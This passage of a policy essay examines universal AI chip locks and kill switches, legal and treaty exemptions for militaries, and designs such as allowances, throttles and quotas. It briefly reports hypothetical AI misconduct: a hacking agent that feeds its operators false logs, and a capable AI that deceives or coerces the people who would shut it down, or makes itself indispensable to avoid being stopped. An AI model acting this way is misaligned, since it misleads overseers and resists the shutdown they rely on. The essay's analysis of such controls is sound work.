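Like chemicals, AI chips belong mostly to civilian companies, and the same product can serve a hospital or an army. A chip treaty could require declarations like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, with thresholds that exempt small users. It could also give every country the same small allowance for military safety research, as the convention does for nerve agents.

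Advanced AI looks more like nuclear weapons than nerve gas in military value. If the United States and China both expected superintelligence to decide a future war, neither would give it up as readily as nerve gas. A more modest agreement, like New START, could have both countries accept the same cap on training and keep the systems they already have. That would be easier to negotiate if they had similar amounts of compute. A country far behind would probably see an equal cap as a way to keep it from catching up.

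Hidden AI work is harder to detect from abroad than a nuclear test, because a training run produces no shock wave that foreign instruments can record. An AI treaty would therefore rely heavily on inspectors, who could face the same obstacles as in Syria.

Buterin's lock has a more automatic default than any of the five treaties, because the chips stop without anyone having to accuse a particular army or win a vote. A country that left the scheme would still need the weekly signatures for its locked chips, so leaving would not help its military much until it broke the locks or found other chips. North Korea, by contrast, could leave the NPT with its reactor still working. Generals whose forces would depend on locked chips would probably warn their government about this before it joined.

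## Can a law apply to everyone without exception?

A government that joined a treaty on AI chips would still have to apply it at home, where its own officials would choose whom to inspect and prosecute. Legal philosophers have long proposed binding officials with general rules to prevent favouritism. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that legislators should write laws without knowing whom they will affect, and should obey those laws themselves. He thought that a person who obeys such a law is not subject to anyone else's will, because nobody designed it with that person in mind.

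Hayek accepted that some laws have to treat groups differently. His test was whether most people inside the group and most people outside it would accept the distinction. Soldiers would probably accept a military exemption from an AI halt, but the companies that had to stop work might not.

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller described eight ways a ruler can fail to make law, including deciding every case separately, without rules, and publishing rules that officials ignore. Fuller treated the idea that a law should name nobody as a separate matter of fairness, because a law that names someone can still be a rule. A law can fail his standard without naming anyone if officials apply it only to their opponents.

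### Laws that fit one actor

The US Constitution bans bills of attainder, which are statutes that punish a particular person or group without a trial. In 1946 the Supreme Court used the ban to strike down a law that stopped the pay of three named government employees whom congressmen considered subversive. Congress may still single out a person by name if the law does not punish them. In 1977 the Court upheld a law that put Richard Nixon's presidential papers under government control, calling him "a legitimate class of one". The ban covers only punishment, so it would not stop Congress from exempting a favoured company.

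Legislators can single out one actor without naming it. Germany had promised to give several countries any lower tariff it gave to others. Its tariff law of 1902 then set a special rate for brown or dappled cattle reared at least 300 metres above sea level that spent a month each summer above 800 metres. Swiss cattle could qualify, but Danish and Dutch cattle could not.

The 1967 cut-off date in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty works the same way. One useful test is whether anyone else could join the group later. A growing AI company can cross the $500 million revenue threshold in New York's law, whereas a country that had not tested a bomb before 1967 can never meet the treaty's cut-off. A rule can pass this test and still fit only one actor for years, as could happen with an exemption for "any agency with a classified data centre above 60 megawatts".

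Ordinary words can also leave out the government. American courts presume that "person" in a statute does not include the federal government, a rule the Supreme Court applied in *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019). The superintelligence ban proposed by Sanders and Casar covers every "person or entity", but the defence department could argue that neither word includes the department unless the bill's definitions expressly include federal agencies.

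### A presidential power to exempt

Even an express statement may not be enough. In 1970 Congress amended the Clean Air Act, the main U.S. air pollution law, to make federal agencies obey pollution rules "to the same extent that any person is subject to such requirements". Federal officials accepted the emission limits but denied that their facilities needed state permits, and President Nixon made this official policy in December 1973, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Sixth Circuit Holds Federal Facilities Immune From State Implementation Plan Permit Requirements*. The U.S. Supreme Court quoted the 1970 wording in *Hancock v. Train* (1976) but agreed with the officials. Congress rewrote the section in 1977, and the Congressional Research Service's *Exemptions for Military Activities in Federal Environmental Laws* explains that it now covers permits and "any requirement whether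 substantive or procedural".

The president can still exempt a federal facility, but the official text on GovInfo requires a finding that this is in the "paramount interest of the United States". Each exemption lasts up to a year, according to PolicyRisk's *Control of Pollution From Federal Facilities*. Under the 1977 changes, the president can also exempt military weapons, aircraft and vehicles as whole classes, and must reconsider the need only every three years, according to the notes to the statute on Counsel Stack. An agency cannot exempt itself. Its head must ask the president through the budget office, and the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives an opinion, under an executive order on the U.S. Department of Energy's website.

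In 2025 President Trump used a different provision of the Act to exempt private plants. No president had used this power before. According to EPA's *Clean Air Act Section 112 Presidential Exemption Information*, the president can exempt a plant from limits on hazardous pollutants only if the technology to meet them is not available and the exemption serves national security. An exemption lasts up to two years, and the president can renew it. In March 2025 the EPA invited companies to apply by email before the end of the month.

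ProPublica obtained about 3,000 pages of the emails. In one, the manager of a Pennsylvania power plant wrote that keeping the plant's costs low was important for national security. The plant burns coal waste and uses much of its electricity to mine bitcoin. Trump approved its exemption 11 days after the email. By mid-July 2026, he had exempted about 200 plants in 39 states and Puerto Rico, according to a later ProPublica count. More than 70 of the first 180 or so had faced formal EPA enforcement in the previous five years.

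NRDC, an environmental group suing over the exemptions, calculates in *A Free Pass to Polluters* that they cover a third of coal-fired power plants and nearly half of the commercial sterilisation industry. Trump exempted every coke oven, so no coke producer gained an advantage over another. But he exempted only one of the country's two primary copper smelters.

The White House said that critical industries could not keep operating under the stricter standards and that the required technology did not exist. Several utilities had publicly said they were already installing controls to meet those standards, which weakens the second claim. Freeport-McMoRan, which owns the exempted smelter, argued that compliance would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and barely reduce emissions. Cost is not one of the two legal conditions for an exemption, though the argument may be a good objection to the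 rule.

Trump exempted the chemical plants on a list attached to the White House's *Regulatory Relief for Certain Stationary Sources to Promote American Chemical Manufacturing Security*. The EPA published a similar list of 47 power plants without giving the grounds for each exemption, according to the American Public Power Association. The EPA told ProPublica that it had played no role in the exemption decisions. One exempted factory does not appear to exist. A president with a similar power over an AI halt could exempt a developer by adding its name to a list.

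The coal plants' exemptions were to run from July 2027 to July 2029, according to the EPA. In February 2026 the administration rolled back the stricter rule itself, which in effect made the exemptions permanent.

### Laws that officials do not enforce

A president can also exempt someone without written power to do so. In April 2024 Congress barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing TikTok in the United States after 19 January 2025 unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. Legislators feared that China's government could use the app to collect Americans' data or influence what they saw. Although the law named ByteDance, an appeals court held that it was not a bill of attainder because a forced sale was not a punishment. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected a free-speech challenge to the law two days before the deadline.

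On 20 January, his first day in office, Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. He issued four more such orders by late September. The law allowed a single extension of up to 90 days if the president certified to Congress that binding agreements for a sale were in place, but Trump's orders did not rely on that provision. A joint venture led by Oracle and other investors took over TikTok's American app in January 2026, a year after the deadline.

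The fines for carrying TikTok could reach $5,000 per user, or $850 billion for its 170 million American users. Apple and Google therefore kept TikTok out of their app stores until February 2025, when Attorney General Pam Bondi assured them they would not face penalties. A later attorney general might have disputed those assurances. A company that relies on such assurances has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the government, so officials who decline to enforce a law can gain influence over the company they spare.

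American courts rarely review decisions not to enforce a law. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners awaiting lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs it had not approved for executions. The agency declined, and the prisoners sued. The Supreme Court ruled that judges should normally not review an agency's refusal to enforce. It reasoned that an agency has to decide which cases deserve its limited staff and money, and that it does not coerce anyone by refusing to act. The Court left room for exceptions, such as when Congress has set guidelines for enforcement or an agency has in effect abandoned its legal duties.

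A defendant can complain that prosecutors spared other people, but *United States v. Armstrong* (1996) makes this hard to prove. Black defendants charged with crack cocaine offences in Los Angeles asked for the prosecutors' records, pointing out that all 24 such cases closed by the federal defender's office in 1991 had involved Black defendants. The Court refused because they had not shown that prosecutors had spared similar people of other races, although the records might have contained that evidence. An AI company would have the same difficulty if it needed to compare its case with a competitor's classified project. Anthropic persuaded a California court that the Pentagon had retaliated against it, but that case concerned government purchasing rather than a prosecution.

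### Security clauses in treaties

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), signed in 1947, requires its members to treat one another's goods equally. However, Article XXI lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action concerns nuclear materials, military supplies, or a war or other international emergency. The United States has long argued that each member alone can judge whether its action qualifies.

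A panel of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which now administers the agreement, rejected that view in 2019. Ukraine had complained that Russia was restricting the transit of Ukrainian goods to Central Asia. The panel held that it could decide whether an emergency existed, but that if one did, Russia had wide freedom to choose a response with a plausible link to its security. Russia won, and the panel considered it irrelevant who had caused the emergency. If an AI treaty had the same clause, an army could therefore help create a crisis and then be excused from the treaty because of it.

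Another panel used this reading in 2020 to criticise a failure to enforce the law. Saudi Arabia had broken off relations with Qatar and did not prosecute a broadcaster that pirated a Qatari sports channel. The panel accepted there was an emergency, but saw no plausible link between Saudi security and not prosecuting the broadcaster.

In December 2022, WTO panels ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium because there was no emergency of the kind the security exception requires. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had lacked enough members to hear cases since 2019 because the United States had blocked new appointments. The rulings never took legal effect, so the WTO's strongest member could escape them even though the panels had read the exception narrowly.

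Climate negotiators exempted militaries first explicitly and later by leaving gaps in the reporting rules. During the talks on the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, the Pentagon worried that emission limits would restrict training and operations. American negotiators secured a decision that countries would leave emissions from multilateral operations under the UN Charter out of their national totals, but the United States never ratified the protocol. The totals also excluded fuel for international flights and shipping, including military use.

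The 2015 Paris Agreement contains no military exemption. But countries set their own targets, and they can merge military emissions with other figures to protect secrets, or leave out much of the detail. Scientists for Global Responsibility and the Conflict and Environment Observatory estimated in 2022 that militaries cause about 5.5 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, but the figure is very uncertain because so few militaries publish complete data. An AI treaty with no military exemption could have the same weakness if militaries did their own reporting.

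### A universal duty with a selective use

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994 required every American telephone carrier to build its network so that agencies with legal authority could tap a customer's calls. Regulators extended the duty to broadband and many internet telephone companies in 2005. No carrier could attract customers by offering a network that was impossible to tap. But officials choose whose calls to intercept, usually with a court order, and the duty does not cover private networks, such as a military's own.

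Intruders can exploit the same equipment. In 2004 and 2005 someone secretly activated wiretapping functions in Vodafone's Greek network and listened to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. In 2024 American officials disclosed that hackers linked to China had broken into several American carriers and copied some information about court-ordered surveillance. China could have used that information to learn which of its suspected agents the United States was watching.

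A law requiring a per-device lock in every AI chip would resemble CALEA. Every manufacturer would have the same duty, but whoever controlled the licences, legally or through theft, could choose which data centres to shut down.

### Letting citizens sue

Several American environmental laws let private citizens sue a polluter when the government does not. A current Clean Air Act case will test whether such a suit can succeed against an AI company that supplies the military. In July 2025 Mississippi's regulator told xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, that it did not need air permits for the gas turbines powering its Colossus 2 data centre, because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than a year. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued in April 2026. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that the NAACP wants pollution controls and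 penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. A company building giant data centres might pay that penalty, about $45 million a year per violation, but it would have more trouble coping with an order to stop the turbines.

In June the Justice Department asked to join the case and end it. Its filing, *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), argues that the Constitution gives the executive branch the power to decide when to enforce federal law, and cites *Heckler* to argue that judges should not review the executive's reasons. The Pentagon's AI chief said that Grok, xAI's model, had helped American forces strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours. xAI told an appeals court in October that the military was relying on Grok for targeting in an ongoing conflict, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026).

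The government had never before joined a citizen suit against a private defendant to demand its dismissal. Harvard EELP's *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits* adds that no court had accepted the government's central argument. The Act blocks a citizen suit if the government is already "diligently prosecuting" the polluter, but here it was not prosecuting at all. *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits*, by the American law firm Beveridge & Diamond, warns that if the government wins, it could end such suits whenever they conflict with its priorities, possibly under other laws too.

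Judge Debra Brown ruled on 19 October that the government could join the NAACP's pollution suit over xAI's turbines but could not end it on its own, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). Four days later the government asked her to declare that the suit could not proceed if the government objected, according to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026). On 30 October she rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case. She held that the turbines were not exempt as "mobile sources", and that citizens who sue "on their own behalf" do not take over the executive's power. She has not decided whether xAI must pay penalties or stop the turbines.

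The NAACP could sue because people knew about the turbines and lived near them. Nobody would have similar evidence of harm from a secret military training run. A 1978 law made it a crime to wiretap Americans for intelligence purposes without following its procedures, which usually required a court order. From October 2001 the NSA intercepted some Americans' international calls without court orders, on President Bush's authority. The public learned of this four years later from *The New York Times*. An appeals court then dismissed a lawsuit because the plaintiffs could not prove that the agency had listened to them, and in 2008 Congress protected from lawsuits the telephone companies that had helped.

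### Duties, deadlines and reasons

Congress can also give officials a duty instead of a choice. The Clean Air Act, for example, lets citizens sue the EPA for failing to perform a mandatory duty. This approach works best for a specific task with a deadline and less well for enforcement. In *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), the Supreme Court held that Colorado police had discretion over whether to arrest people who broke restraining orders, even though the state law used the word "shall."

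For military AI, Congress could require an inspector with security clearance to visit every government data centre above a certain size each year and report to its intelligence committees. Unlike a private plaintiff, the inspector would not need to prove personal harm. A president could still leave a secret site off the inspector's list, but officials who knew about the site would then have to conceal it from Congress.

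Automatic expiry is weak if the person who granted an exemption can also renew it. Bush renewed the wiretapping programme about every 45 days, more than 30 times before it became public. Senators Sheldon Whitehouse and Adam Schiff have proposed requiring Congress's consent for a president to exempt plants from the Clean Air Act. Congress could consider a secret military exemption in a closed session, although its members might approve it as readily as the president did.

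A duty to publish reasons would at least reveal some exemptions. In 1994, workers at a secret Air Force site near Groom Lake in Nevada, often called Area 51, sued over the burning of toxic waste in open pits. President Clinton responded in 1995 by exempting the site from any requirement in the hazardous waste law to disclose classified information about it. The law limits such exemptions to a year, but he and his successors renewed this one every year for well over a decade. The notices confirmed that the site existed and that presidents took responsibility for the secrecy, but they did not identify the substances the workers had breathed.

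Someone must also be able to challenge the published reasons. When environmental groups sued over the 2025 pollution exemptions, the government replied that the groups lacked legal standing.

### Relief for one as relief for all

GATT has a stronger rule for tariffs. Under its most-favoured-nation clause, a country that lowers a tariff for one member must generally lower it for all members. An AI halt could have a similar clause, so that if the president exempted the defence department, every developer in the same position could resume work. A prosecuted company could use that exemption as a defence in court, without waiting for an official to exempt the company too.

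Legislators would have to define "the same position" broadly, or officials could describe the exempt actor as narrowly as Germany described Swiss cows. They would also have to treat a long failure to prosecute as an exemption. Otherwise, officials could spare the defence department without formally exempting it.

This clause would discourage an open exemption, because a government that wanted its army to be ahead would not want to free every competitor. It would also make a bad exemption more dangerous, since one decision could end the halt for everybody. If a government secretly exempted a programme, a company would have to discover the exemption, prove it in court and overcome a claim that the evidence was a state secret. However, a leaked signature for Buterin's lock would free the other chips without a judge's permission.

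## What is lost when no exception is possible?

Buterin's signers cannot permit one chip at a time, so a leaked signature would let every covered chip run. For the same reason, they could not exempt a hospital from a halt, even if nobody objected. A halt would therefore do more harm, and people who expect that harm may doubt that the signers would ever go through with it.

### Exceptions that people would want

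Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to check brain scans for strokes at night, when no radiologist is on duty. If the model runs on covered chips, patients will wait longer during a halt. *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, 2026) reports that hospitals now plan how to switch off an AI tool before they launch it. Those plans prepare them to lose one tool, but a halt could disable many on the same day. A hospital could move a small model to consumer hardware, which Buterin's lock would not cover.

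Power companies may find it increasingly hard to operate without AI. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming essential to running the American energy grid, and that a failed control system at a utility could leave people without electricity or water. They expect AI to gradually replace workers who could otherwise step in. A halt in 2030 might therefore do much more damage than one today. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) quotes a scenario in which AI systems seize control of energy networks and governments respond by removing AI from critical infrastructure. Public services then deteriorate, which adds to the unrest.

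People defending a network against a cyberattack would also want an exception. Mythos 5, one of the two models Anthropic switched off in June 2026, was a less restricted version for approved cyber defenders and infrastructure companies, according to WinBuzzer's *U.S. Order Forces Anthropic to Suspend Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration among cybersecurity and technology customers. Lutnick could restore access for selected defenders after two weeks. If hackers attacked a power grid during a halt under Buterin's scheme, the signers would have to let everyone's chips run again or leave the defenders without theirs.

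Safety researchers have a particularly good claim to an exception, since a halt is meant to give people time to prepare. Some of that preparation would involve testing dangerous models, which takes chips. Rozenshtein (2026) described a similar problem in June in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Controls on a model's weights could bar some of Anthropic's foreign researchers from the model, even though the company might need them to fix the flaw that worried the government.

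Finally, people might want to stop one reckless developer while the others carry on. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical mid-sized firm that builds a hacking agent and runs it on rented chips. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and feeds the firm false logs so that nobody notices. The paper lists six responses, starting with monitoring, followed by steps such as revoking the agent's passwords and closing the data centre. Cutting off the electricity comes last because it is the least precise and most costly. Stopping every AI chip in the world would be far less precise still.

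The signers would not have to use the lock against this firm, because a court could order the data centre to close whether or not its chips had a universal lock. Congress is considering another targeted tool, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require advanced developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their own systems. Keeping such tools would preserve useful targeting, but officials could still misuse them against a company they disliked.

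### A stop too costly to use

The American government restricted two of Anthropic's models for only 18 days, and Anthropic's older models kept working throughout. But *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that one customer told a court that losing access was making its business less viable. Rasser also warns that unpredictable shutdowns push customers towards Chinese models. A worldwide halt would leave customers fewer alternatives, but it would put the signers under much more pressure to end it.

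Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, who thinks people would have little incentive to use a kill switch even if it were trivial to build, because a shutdown would put them at a competitive disadvantage and disrupt their operations. The signers' warnings will have little effect on a developer who thinks they would never shut down the world's hospitals and banks to stop it.

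The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this kind of problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain, and announces that it will not pay for dams there. People realise that once there are enough houses, protecting them will be worth the money, so they build anyway and the government pays for the dams. Each of its decisions is sensible at the time, but it ends up with houses in the wrong place. It would have done better with a rule against dams that it could not break.

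One argument for a lock that allows no exceptions is that the prospect of an exemption discourages hospitals from preparing for a halt. If officials can exempt hospitals from a halt, they will probably do so once patients are in danger. A hospital that expects this has less reason to pay for backup staff or equipment. A developer also has a reason to sell its models to hospitals, power companies and the army, because officials will hesitate to stop a company that all of them need. If everyone knew that no exemption was possible, more hospitals would prepare and a halt would do less harm.

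But the signers would still have to decide each week whether to sign. Hospitals might skip the backups because they expect the signers to back down, which would make a halt more harmful and give the signers a better reason to back down. A universal lock would therefore keep the signers from exempting particular users, but not from calling off the halt for everyone.

The signers could try to bind themselves by publishing a trigger, such as a commitment to stop signing if any model passes a certain test of its ability to make biological weapons. They might choose the wrong test, and someone would still have to judge whether a model had passed it. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) argues that lawmakers who want kill switches have left it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.

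Later economists looked for a compromise between fixed rules and complete discretion. In a 1992 model of central banking, Susanne Lohmann found that a government does best by appointing an independent banker who strongly dislikes inflation, while keeping the power to overrule the banker if it accepts a penalty. The penalty deters the government from interfering in ordinary times but not in a severe crisis. An AI halt could similarly permit exceptions that carry a penalty for whoever grants them.

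### An invented comparison

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows when a universal stop would be worth its extra cost. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units and has a probability *p* of happening if nobody acts. A targeted stop costs 10 units but exempts actors who account for 40 per cent of the danger, while a universal stop costs 100 units and exempts nobody. Assume that each stop eliminates all the danger from the actors it covers.

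The targeted stop leaves 40 per cent of the danger in place, so its total expected loss is 10 + 400*p*, where *p* is the chance of catastrophe. The universal stop has a loss of 100 whatever *p* is. The two are equal when *p* is 22.5 per cent. At 10 per cent, the targeted stop is better because its expected loss is 50. At 50 per cent, its expected loss is 210, so the universal stop is better. Below about 1.7 per cent, doing nothing has a lower expected loss than either.

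The answer depends heavily on how much of the danger lies with the exempted actors.

| Share of the danger that lies with exempted actors | Universal stop is better if the chance of catastrophe exceeds |
|---|---|
| 5% | Never better |
| 10% | 90% |
| 20% | 45% |
| 40% | 22.5% |
| 60% | 15% |
| 80% | 11.25% |

Much of the disagreement about exemptions may be about the first column. Buterin considers militaries the most likely source of a catastrophe, so he would presumably choose a row near the bottom. Someone who thinks commercial laboratories are years ahead of any army would choose one near the top and rarely want a universal stop.

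The calculation also leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- Officials might abuse the power to target. In June the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, according to Rozenshtein, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the action against Anthropic. If the expected harm from abuse were 30 units, the threshold would fall from 22.5 to 15 per cent.
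- Exempted actors might hire the researchers and rent the chips that a targeted stop leaves idle. If this raised their share of the danger from 40 to 50 per cent, the threshold would be 18 per cent.
- A universal stop would miss actors with unlocked chips. If they accounted for 20 per cent of the danger, the threshold would rise to 45 per cent.
- Officials might be unwilling to use the more expensive tool. Suppose they would use a targeted stop nine times out of ten when it was needed, but a universal stop only half the time. The expected costs would then be 9 + 460*p* and 50 + 500*p*, so the targeted stop would be better however likely the catastrophe was.

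The last of these illustrates the credibility problem numerically and gives designers a reason to look for a uniform control with a loss much smaller than 100.

### A small allowance for every chip

Buterin wants to be able to cut the world's compute by 90 to 99 per cent. One way would be to let every chip run briefly each week without signatures. A 90 per cent cut would leave each chip almost 17 hours a week, and a 99 per cent cut about 100 minutes.

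A hospital that normally used two chips around the clock would need 20 to maintain the same service under a 90 per cent cut. It could buy spare chips beforehand or rent chip hours from other owners during the halt, though AI developers might outbid it. Safety researchers could continue with smaller experiments.

The designers would set the allowance before the chips left the factory, so nobody could later raise it for a favoured user. The chips would not check what kind of work they were doing, so a ministry with enough of them would not have to disguise its work. A government that took over a million H100s could get as much work from their 10 per cent allowances as from 100,000 chips running full time. That is enough to reach the old American reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about a month. With a 1 per cent allowance, it would take nine or ten months.

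Because each chip gets the same allowance, owners with more chips therefore get more in total. Designers could make it harder to pool these allowances by also limiting how quickly chips exchange data during a halt, since large training runs depend on fast connections. This limit would have little effect on a hospital with a small model.

### Slowing chips down

Engineers could also make the chips slower. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, by Haiyue Ma and colleagues at Princeton, simulates slowing an Nvidia A100 chip by restricting its memory, so that its processors spend more time waiting for data.

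A language model first reads the user's request and then writes an answer piece by piece. In the simulations, cutting a shared memory store to an eighth of its size slowed the reading by 80 per cent but the writing by only 3 per cent. Making the same store respond eight times more slowly slowed the writing by 80 per cent and the reading by 3 per cent. A real throttle would probably need both restrictions. The changes took full effect within about a twentieth of a second and would need very little extra circuitry.

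The researchers also tested the restrictions on six other kinds of work, including scientific computing and graphics. These slowed much less than the language models, apart from one physics program that relied on the same memory as the AI. Switching off some of the chip's processor cores, however, slowed almost everything. A memory throttle might therefore spare conventional engineering simulations during a halt, but it would still slow a hospital's language model, which does the same kind of calculation as an army's.

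An 80 per cent cut is smaller than Buterin wants, and an owner could make up for it with five times as many chips. The simulations also covered only the running of finished models. Nobody has built the throttle into a chip or measured its effect on training.

Ma and colleagues leave open who would control a chip's speed. They suggest that the chip could detect dangerous behaviour itself or respond to a signed message from a trusted authority. To stop the authority from slowing every chip except a ministry's, the chips could accept messages containing only a week number and one of eight speeds. The chips would also need proof that each message had been published. Otherwise, the authority's signers could publish a slow setting and secretly sign a fast one for the ministry.

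The throttle responds to how a program uses memory, so a ministry could not get a military project past it by renaming the project. The ministry would have to rewrite its software to need less of whatever the throttle restricts. Ma and colleagues think this would gain little, because standard AI software already adapts to the memory available. Their simulations do not include a determined state's engineers, who might also alter the chip.

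### Exceptions for certain uses

A halt could permit or forbid work according to its type instead of its owner. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) distinguishes training a model, adjusting it after the main training, and running it. A halt might switch chips off or let them run work that inspectors have verified. If only new training were dangerous, a ban on training would let hospitals and cyber defenders keep using existing models. But the ban would not stop anyone from running a dangerous model that already existed.

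Manufacturers could build this exception into the hardware by making chips that run finished models but cannot train new ones efficiently. No official could then grant or refuse it to a particular owner. Barnett and colleagues think such chips would take significant effort to develop, but do not count them among the least developed ideas. A ministry with enough of these chips might use them for training despite the inefficiency, and it would also have an incentive to hoard ordinary chips.

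Al Ramiah and colleagues would let ordinary chips continue with smaller jobs and block only training runs above an agreed size. A ministry could try to split a large run into smaller ones, each starting from the model the last one produced. To prevent this, inspectors would have to count all the compute used on a model from the start, which they could not do without the ministry's records.

The boundary between training and use is also becoming less clear. Developers increasingly train models by having them attempt problems and rewarding the successful attempts, so much of the training is running the model. A ministry could describe those attempts as ordinary use. It could likewise describe a search for flaws in a rival's power grid as research into protecting its own, because both use similar software.

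Somebody would have to decide which uses qualified. If a regulator could approve uses one by one, it could exempt a ministry by approving a use that nobody else had, as German legislators did with Swiss cattle. A short list that the signers could not change during a halt would be safer. But it might leave out an urgent use that nobody had thought of, and inspectors would still need to tell what the chips were doing. Barnett and colleagues think monitoring at data centres is ready for use, but they rate the readiness of monitoring through software or special chip hardware as low.

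### Equal quotas

An equal quota would limit large owners more than small ones. Suppose a developer has 30,000 chips and a hospital has 100. A quota of 1,000 chips per owner would not affect the hospital, but the developer would lose almost 97 per cent of its compute.

Whoever set the quota would have to define what counts as an owner. A company could create 30 subsidiaries with 1,000 chips each, and a defence ministry could divide its chips among the army, the navy and several research institutes. If the quota applied to countries, the United States and Luxembourg might get the same amount, which no American government would accept. Quotas based on population would favour India and China, while quotas based on existing compute would favour the United States.

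Enforcing a quota inside the chips would also require a way to tell one owner's chips from another's. Per-device licences could do this, but whoever issued them could quietly give the ministry more than its share, so the quota would be equal only if the issuer were honest.

Barnett and colleagues describe a less intrusive limit, a worldwide halt to the production of new AI chips. Hospitals' existing chips would keep running, and nobody would need to know who owned them. Barnett and colleagues think rival states could easily check that the factories had stopped. In 2025 they cited forecasts that AI compute would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030, so an early halt could make a large difference. It would not stop a dangerous model that could run on existing chips, and it would preserve the lead of whoever had the most chips. Governments would decide which chips counted, and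 one that wanted an exemption could claim that its factory was making processors for radar.

### Temporary relief for everyone

In an emergency, the signers could briefly lift a halt for everyone. During an attack on a power grid, for example, they might publish a permission that lets any chip run for 48 hours. The grid's defenders could then use their models, and the chips would stop again without anyone having to enforce the deadline.

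Dangerous projects would get the same 48 hours. A developer with 100,000 H100s could complete about 7 per cent of a 10²⁶-operation training run in that time. One such permission might be acceptable, but 14 would be enough for the whole run. A powerful government could press for more by exaggerating an attack or claiming that the last one was not over. Expiry would not help much if the signers kept renewing the permission. The chips could be designed to accept only three emergency permissions a year, but defenders would then get no help in a fourth emergency.

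Relief could instead go to everyone who met a published standard. Rasser proposes an American agency that would apply the same process to every developer. Its response would match the danger, from requiring a company to fix a flaw to temporarily restricting its model. In an emergency, the agency would have 72 hours for an initial review and 30 days for a written decision, and its order would lapse if it missed a deadline.

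This would have been a clear improvement on the government's letter to Anthropic, because other companies could have compared their treatment with the published reasons. But the agency would still decide which facts made two companies different. A laboratory with military contracts might get a milder restriction by arguing, partly from secret evidence, that its customers were more trustworthy. Requiring the agency to give every similar developer the same relief would discourage such favours, which is roughly what the cost does in Lohmann's model.

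### Accidents and threats

A universal lock could also stop chips when nobody wanted it to. Under the 4-of-5 rule considered earlier, the illustrative risk of an accidental stop was 5 per cent a year, or about 40 per cent over ten years. The stop might last only a week, but it would come without warning, whereas a planned halt could give hospitals time to call in extra staff.

In *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, McEachran (2026) advises organisations to plan for a shutdown that might disrupt work around the world. The signers could help by rehearsing, perhaps with an announced stop of one hour each year. Hospitals and utilities would find out which of their systems failed while the damage was still small. Rehearsals would also make a real halt more believable, because developers would have seen the signers carry one out.

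Someone could threaten a stop to extract concessions. Under Buterin's 3-of-3 rule, a government that controlled one signer could withhold that signature until other countries lifted their sanctions. This would also stop the government's own covered chips, which should make it hesitate. But a country with few AI-dependent services or a large reserve of unlocked chips would lose less than its opponents, so the lock could give the most power to the states it restricted least.

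Countries already worry about this kind of pressure. Within hours of the American order in June, European politicians and commentators described it as a "kill switch" aimed at Europe, according to Christakis (2026), a law professor who disagrees with them. Buterin's lock would prevent the United States from switching off Europe alone. But that might not comfort European governments much, because a signer could still switch off Europe along with everyone else.

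An AI system might also threaten or deceive the signers. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system could persuade, mislead or coerce the people who would otherwise order a shutdown. It could also make itself harder to stop by taking over work that hospitals and utilities cannot do without.

Requiring at least two signers to refuse before the chips stopped would make blackmail by a single government harder, but would also make a justified halt harder to start. A permanent 10 per cent allowance would make both blackmail and accidents less harmful, because hospitals and power companies could keep their most urgent systems running until the signatures resumed.

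## Why would powerful actors accept such a control?

A permanent allowance might satisfy hospitals and power companies, but a worldwide lock would also need consent from the governments that would lose an exemption. Either the United States or China could keep the scheme from working, and each can now exempt its own military from any AI rule it passes. The companies that would build the lock, above all Nvidia, make their money selling chips without one.

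### When a binding limit is worth accepting

In 2025 an interviewer asked US Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable. He said he did not know, and asked, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) uses his answer to illustrate the assurance dilemma, in which two rivals would both gain from an agreement but neither can be sure the other will keep it.

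The table uses invented numbers. The first number in each cell is what the outcome is worth to the United States, and the second is what it is worth to China.

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

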